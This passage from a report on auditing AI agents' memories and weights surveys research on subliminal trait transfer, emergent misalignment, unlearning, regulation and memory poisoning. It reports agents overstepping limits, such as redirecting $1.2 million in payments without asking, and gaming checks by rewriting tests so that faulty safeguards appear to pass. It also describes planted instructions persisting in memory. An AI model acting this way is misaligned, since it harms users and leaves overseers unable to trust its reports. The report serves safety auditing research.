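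LEDGER searches for affected facts even when a user only describes what to forget. With this search, no deleted value reached the model, whereas the full history supplied one on 46 test questions and Mem0 did on 18. The comparison put the full history and Mem0 at a disadvantage, because Islam and colleagues gave them a delete function that needed the number of the original message. LEDGER does not delete from old backups or run logs. An auditor wants those logs kept, but a customer wants a deleted password removed from them, so a company has to redact the logs as well as the notes.

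### Traits that pass through unrelated training data

Nobody can read a lesson in a model's weights, and an auditor who reads the training data instead may miss it too. This happens in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The usual experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
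3. They train a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one such experiment, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student chose cats in 91.1 per cent of answers, compared with 2.9 per cent for a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and never for men's,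 so an auditor who tried only men's names would have missed this behaviour.

One explanation is that a model's weights link things that are unrelated in meaning. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* found that making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers, such as 087, more probable, and that making those numbers more probable does the same for "owl". A teacher model that favours owls would then produce those numbers slightly more often, and a student model that learns to produce them would come to favour owls too.

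Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is too fragile to carry traits reliably. In their experiments it was strongest at middling adapter sizes, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and depended on the standing instructions. Wolves were the stated preference in 50.4 per cent of one student's answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no instructions, against 8.9 per cent before training. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) transferred a trait while training all the weights, after altering the teacher's internal signals instead of instructing it. Even a fragile effect is a problem for an auditor, because it is easy to miss if it appears only with certain instructions or takes a slightly different form. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for example, a teacher with a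 preference for emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

The trait usually passes only between copies of the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher's improved letter counting did not pass to a different company's model. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, preferences, such as one for Ronald Reagan, did pass between model families through ordinary text, even though the researchers had removed every mention of him. That text could still contain subtle associations with him, so it wasn't strictly unrelated. A company that trains an agent on its own logs is more exposed, because the teacher and student share a base model.

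Text in the context window seems to pass on hidden preferences much less than training does. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists into a model's context window instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the preference. But Bau Lab made a model favour owls by putting "087" in the prompt, and *Mind Viruses* (2026) cites research in which one agent's messages shift the dispositions of other agents without any of them noticing. Written memory can therefore contain text whose effect no reader would guess, though an auditor can still remove the text and run the task again.

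### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when the training data plainly show what a model is learning, they may not show how widely the training will change its behaviour. Researchers call one such effect emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers did not mention. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave no such answers.

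In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same kind of code, but the broad change did not appear. An auditor who checked only the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

Examples in a context window can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) tested three leading models of the time by putting narrowly harmful examples in their context. With 64 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2 to 17 per cent of the time, and with 256 the rate reached 58 per cent in one case. A folder of notes would rarely contain hundreds of bad examples of one kind, but a log of an agent's past work might. An auditor therefore can't learn all of a file's effects on an agent just by reading it,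 but can still remove the file.

### Tools for auditing weights

Some tools try to turn what a model learned back into text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that starts from the training data and the original model. With the model's weights frozen, SALVE trains a string of numbers, used in place of written instructions, until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while a language model that was given examples from the data and proposed instructions never did.

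SALVE in effect recovers the note that could have replaced the training, so it should work only where such a note exists. Dubiński and colleagues give an example where there may be no such note. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, and a student picked up part of this skill from unrelated text. On new inputs, the student's predictions accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs. No prompt they tried came close, and prompts that described the network or gave up to 128 worked examples always did worse than guessing the average.

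Other tools compare a model before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the same unrelated text and calculated the average change in their internal signals,

d = average of (h_after − h_before)

where h is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. Adding d to the signals made the model write text that resembled the training material, even though the input had nothing to do with it. This can reveal the subject of a secret training set, but the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training. It would also be more likely to tell the billing auditor that a model had trained on deployments than that it had learned to skip a check.

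Once an auditor has identified unwanted knowledge, developers can try to remove it by unlearning. A simple method reverses the training step described earlier,

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

so that the unwanted answers become less probable, while ordinary training on other material protects the model's remaining skills. The knowledge may only be hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied such methods to a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of them. The models recovered up to 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, which the retraining had not included. A model that no longer gives an answer has therefore not necessarily lost it.

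Detaching an adapter avoids this problem, and adapters also let researchers locate an effect. When Nief and colleagues switched an adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the standing instructions, the student model lost most of the preference for an animal that it had learned from its teacher. Even if a company keeps the skill file an adapter was trained on, the auditor still has to test whether the adapter matches the file.

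### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, if they continue to learn after release. Providers must assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". A change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Providers must also limit the risk that a system learns from its own biased outputs. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

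High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anthropic keeps a memory's change history for 30 days, so a provider that relied on this history as its log would have to export the versions to keep them long enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The plan may include changes that the software makes automatically. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new application.

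Both sets of rules apply to the whole system or device and regulate changes by their effect on it. They don't mention an agent's memory files, but a note that alters a diagnosis should probably be treated like retraining that has the same effect. A hospital supplier that wants its agent to keep learning from notes would then have to define in advance what the agent may write and how the supplier will test the results.

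The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models do distinguish between written notes and weight updates. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties if its training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a note involves no training, so it would never count towards that threshold, however much it changed the agent's behavior.

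## Where a readable memory misleads an auditor

The deployment agent's note about the health check was easy to audit because the agent followed it almost every time. In other cases, an auditor can read an agent's entire memory and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

### Notes that have no effect

An agent may never open a note, as often happened in Continual-ARC, or it may load the note and then act as it would have anyway. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested for this by spoiling agents' memories, which held either full records of successful attempts or short lessons drawn from past attempts. They scrambled the text, replaced it with unrelated text or, for lessons only, replaced it with meaningless symbols. Across four memory systems and nine sets of tasks, agents usually did worse with spoiled records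 but about as well with spoiled lessons. Larger models succeeded more often overall, but spoiling their lessons still made little difference.

An auditor who tests a note only by removing it could wrongly conclude that the agent was using its advice. ReasoningBank, one of the systems, stores only lessons, and removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But agents given symbols in place of the lessons did about as well as agents with the real ones, so some of the benefit apparently came from having any block of text there. An auditor should therefore also swap the note for an unrelated one of the same length. If the deployment agent still skipped the health check with an unrelated line in its memory, the advice in the original line would not be the cause.

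A useless note about revenue does little harm, but a safety rule that has no effect falsely reassures the auditor. If an agent's memory contains "Always ask before deleting customer data", the auditor knows only that somebody wanted this rule. The auditor has to test the agent to find out whether it obeys.

The test also needs enough runs to rule out chance. The health-check line had such a large effect that 20 runs were enough. If a note raised the rate of a dangerous action from 1 to 3 per cent, an auditor would need about 770 runs with the note and 770 without it to detect the change four times in five.

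### What the reader adds to the text

A laser's circuit diagram was correct, but it helped most if the reader already knew where to put the capacitor. A note to an agent also relies on the reader's existing understanding, including a sense of when a rule applies.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The agent then started a new session with the note and an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions in its context window. In this session it faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes. One task was to apply settings that would send $1.2 million of supplier payments to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied them without asking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without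 it.

The table shows how often agents took an unsafe action in 100 such tasks from everyday life. Some agents had the full transcript of the chore instead of a note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

An auditor could have spotted part of the problem by reading the notes. A model rated 599 of them, and 93 per cent were rated broader than what the user had said. But the breadth of a note was a poor guide to whether it would lead to unsafe actions. Notes rated in the middle of the scale or below led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, and its unsafe actions also increased.

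Liang and colleagues express the difference with sets. In simplified notation, let H be the situations that the user's remark covered, T those that the note's text covers, and A those in which the agent acts on the note. The agent oversteps in the situations that are in A but not in H,

A ∖ H

An auditor can find the oversteps inside T by comparing the note with the original conversation. Those outside T come from how the model applies the note, so the auditor can find them only by observing the model's behaviour. A transcript adds nothing to what the user said, so T equals H and every overstep comes from how the model applies the transcript. Sonnet 4.6 still overstepped in about a third of tasks when given a transcript.

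Each model in that experiment read its own notes, so the table doesn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading. But reading seems to matter on its own, as in Yang and Fan's tests of identical skill files. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two models that scored 72.4 and 73.5 without help gained 15.6 and 4.8 points, respectively, from the same set of stored skills.

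Models also differ in how readily they accept stored advice. Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* calls this suggestibility and reports that more suggestible models tended to learn more from memory, with a correlation of 0.40. It warns that they may also accept bad advice more easily. A model's use of stored notes can also depend on its other instructions. In Continual-ARC, Qwen saved 0.34 on familiar rules with GLM's notes, but only 0.01 when Lenton and colleagues gave the expert guidance to GLM and not to Qwen.

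An auditor therefore has to test a note with the model and standing instructions the company uses, on tasks both inside and outside the note's intended scope. The auditor also has to repeat the tests after a model upgrade, even if nobody has edited the memory.

An auditor can also learn less from a skill's file the more the skill depends on competence that nobody has written down. The note that status 9 means cancelled leaves little for the model to decide, and a script leaves even less, but a note to use good judgement with late invoices leaves nearly everything to the model. Reading the file therefore reveals least about expert judgement, which may be what companies most want to check.

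### More text than anyone can read

Zhou and colleagues list several public collections of skill files, including SkillsMP with 700,000, SkillNet with more than 300,000 and Skills.sh with more than 90,000. At a minute per file, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need almost six years to read SkillsMP alone. There seem to be no figures on what share of these files anyone has read. A company's own agent will have far fewer notes, but a random check of one note in 20 will still miss a single bad line 95 per cent of the time.

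Reading notes one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless memories became harmful together. Checking every pair of notes for an agent with 400 of them would mean checking 79,800 pairs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that had stored one email about a £15,000 severance payment and another about a £25,000 payment. A summary turned the two payments into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

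Automated review could narrow down what a person has to read, even if many of its alarms are false. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses a request and the memories retrieved for it to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97 per cent of the violations that memory caused in a simulated medical practice and 98 per cent in a simulated university registrar's office. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice and three-fifths in the registrar's office. The share of false alarms will be higher if violations are rarer in ordinary work than in these tests.

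Asking the agent to report its own problems is unlikely to be enough. In a separate experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents whose stored workflows could expose passwords and other credentials. None of the agents flagged the unsafe behaviour.

### Instructions from outsiders

An agent that reads web pages, emails and shared files may save text that an outsider has planted. A planted instruction usually affects one session if the agent has no lasting memory, but a stored one can affect later sessions too. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that got malicious records into agents' memories in 98.2 per cent of attempts, and the instructions persisted across sessions.

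Even a rare failure becomes likely over time. If each contact with outside material has a chance p of leaving a harmful entry that the agent could later retrieve, the chance of at least one after N contacts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a thousand, this reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 contacts. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes that contacts are independent and that nobody detects or deletes anything, so a company that checks its agent's memory should do better.

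A planted instruction can affect the weights only through training, which gives developers a chance to screen it out first. But if they miss it, it may affect more tasks than a planted note would and be harder to remove. A company that trains on its agent's logs therefore has to screen them as carefully as the notes.

To remove planted text, the auditor needs to know where each entry came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that maintaining a memory can change an entry's attribution. A line from a web page could end up in a merged note that looks like the user's instruction. The harness should therefore record each entry's source where the agent can't alter it, and consolidation should preserve it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls over writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*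 (2026) adds expiry and rollback, but treats it as an open question how to roll back a compromised memory without losing useful lessons.

Shared skill files add a further risk because they can contain code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) offered agents attractive public tools that contained malicious code. The agents failed to identify and reject them nearly 93 per cent of the time. Agents that wrote their own tools created and reused ones with potential vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases. Newer models may be more careful, but an agent should not be the only one to approve the tools it uses. Because the code is in a file, a security team can at least scan it before an agent runs it.

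### Memories that make agents less safe without an attack

Ordinary experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect lessons from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models became more willing to carry out these requests. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that succeeded for five of the models, using ReasoningBank. In the last column, longer general instructions replaced the lessons to keep the total length the same.

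| Model | Before | With lessons | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Extra length therefore does not explain the change. The researchers attribute it to the content of the lessons, which describe how to complete tasks and not when to refuse them. That is plausible, but the format may also have contributed. The extra instructions did not appear where lessons normally go, and in the earlier tests of ReasoningBank, even meaningless symbols in that position could improve performance. Adding lessons about refusing made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

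Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding agent, whose refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it had drawn strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, so moving the lessons into the weights would not avoid the problem.

Liang and colleagues showed that a habit learned where it is correct can be dangerous elsewhere. Agents first kept notes while repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct. They then met correct tests that failed because a safeguard was faulty, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. They should have left the test failing and reported the fault. Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 11 per cent of cases without memory, 52 per cent with notes from one repair session, and 99 per cent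 with notes from 15. Opus 4.8 hid it in 41 per cent of cases with notes from ten sessions but 18 per cent with notes from 15, so more experience did not always increase the rate. The study used only six sets of notes for each combination of model and number of sessions.

In most of the hidden cases, the agents had changed the test to expect the faulty result. An auditor who checked only that all the tests were present and passing would have found nothing wrong.

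A single audit can also miss drift that happens as the memory grows. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment with credentials, the risky workflow note stayed the same while unrelated, harmless notes accumulated, and violations became more common in all seven combinations of model and software. An auditor who had approved the workflow note when the memory was nearly empty would have underestimated the risk.

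An auditor could check for this with a method like Al-Tawaha and colleagues'. They save copies of the memory at intervals and give each copy the same test requests, without letting the agent write anything new. They also run the requests with no memory, which matters because the work itself may change. When they replayed a mailbox from the period before the energy company Enron collapsed, even an agent without memory accumulated violations as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

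### The cost of staying readable

Companies also have a financial reason to replace readable notes with something an auditor can't read. On ALFWorld, *LatentSkill* reports 1,210 input tokens per step with the skill text and 440 with the adapter, or about 37,000 and 12,500 over a typical game. At an illustrative price of one euro per million input tokens, a company with a million such tasks a month would save about 25,000 euros a month. Other methods save tokens by compressing text into short sequences of numbers.

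*LatentSkill* also presents reduced exposure of the skill text as a benefit. Readable prompts can reveal a company's procedures, and the model receives them in the same input as text from untrusted sources. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company can keep a procedure from outsiders and still show an auditor the original file in confidence.

Readable notes can save money too. Megagon Labs found that stored critiques of past answers cut reasoning models' thinking tokens by about 32 per cent. The financial incentive to use unreadable memory is therefore strongest where an agent repeatedly loads long instructions that take little reasoning to apply.

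### When readable memory helps an auditor

An auditor has to test an agent's behaviour whether its lessons are stored in notes or in weights. Readable memory makes a failed test easier to explain, because the auditor can search for notes that might have caused the failure and change them one at a time. This works only if the harness has recorded which notes the agent loaded and where they came from, and if the auditor can rerun the same model on a copy of the memory.

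The agent must also use the text itself, not an adapter trained from it, and the text must contain enough of the skill that editing it changes what the agent does. Facts, explicit procedures and scripts usually meet this second condition. When a skill depends mostly on the model's own judgement, the auditor may find nothing in the notes to correct, and is then in much the same position as someone auditing a trained model.
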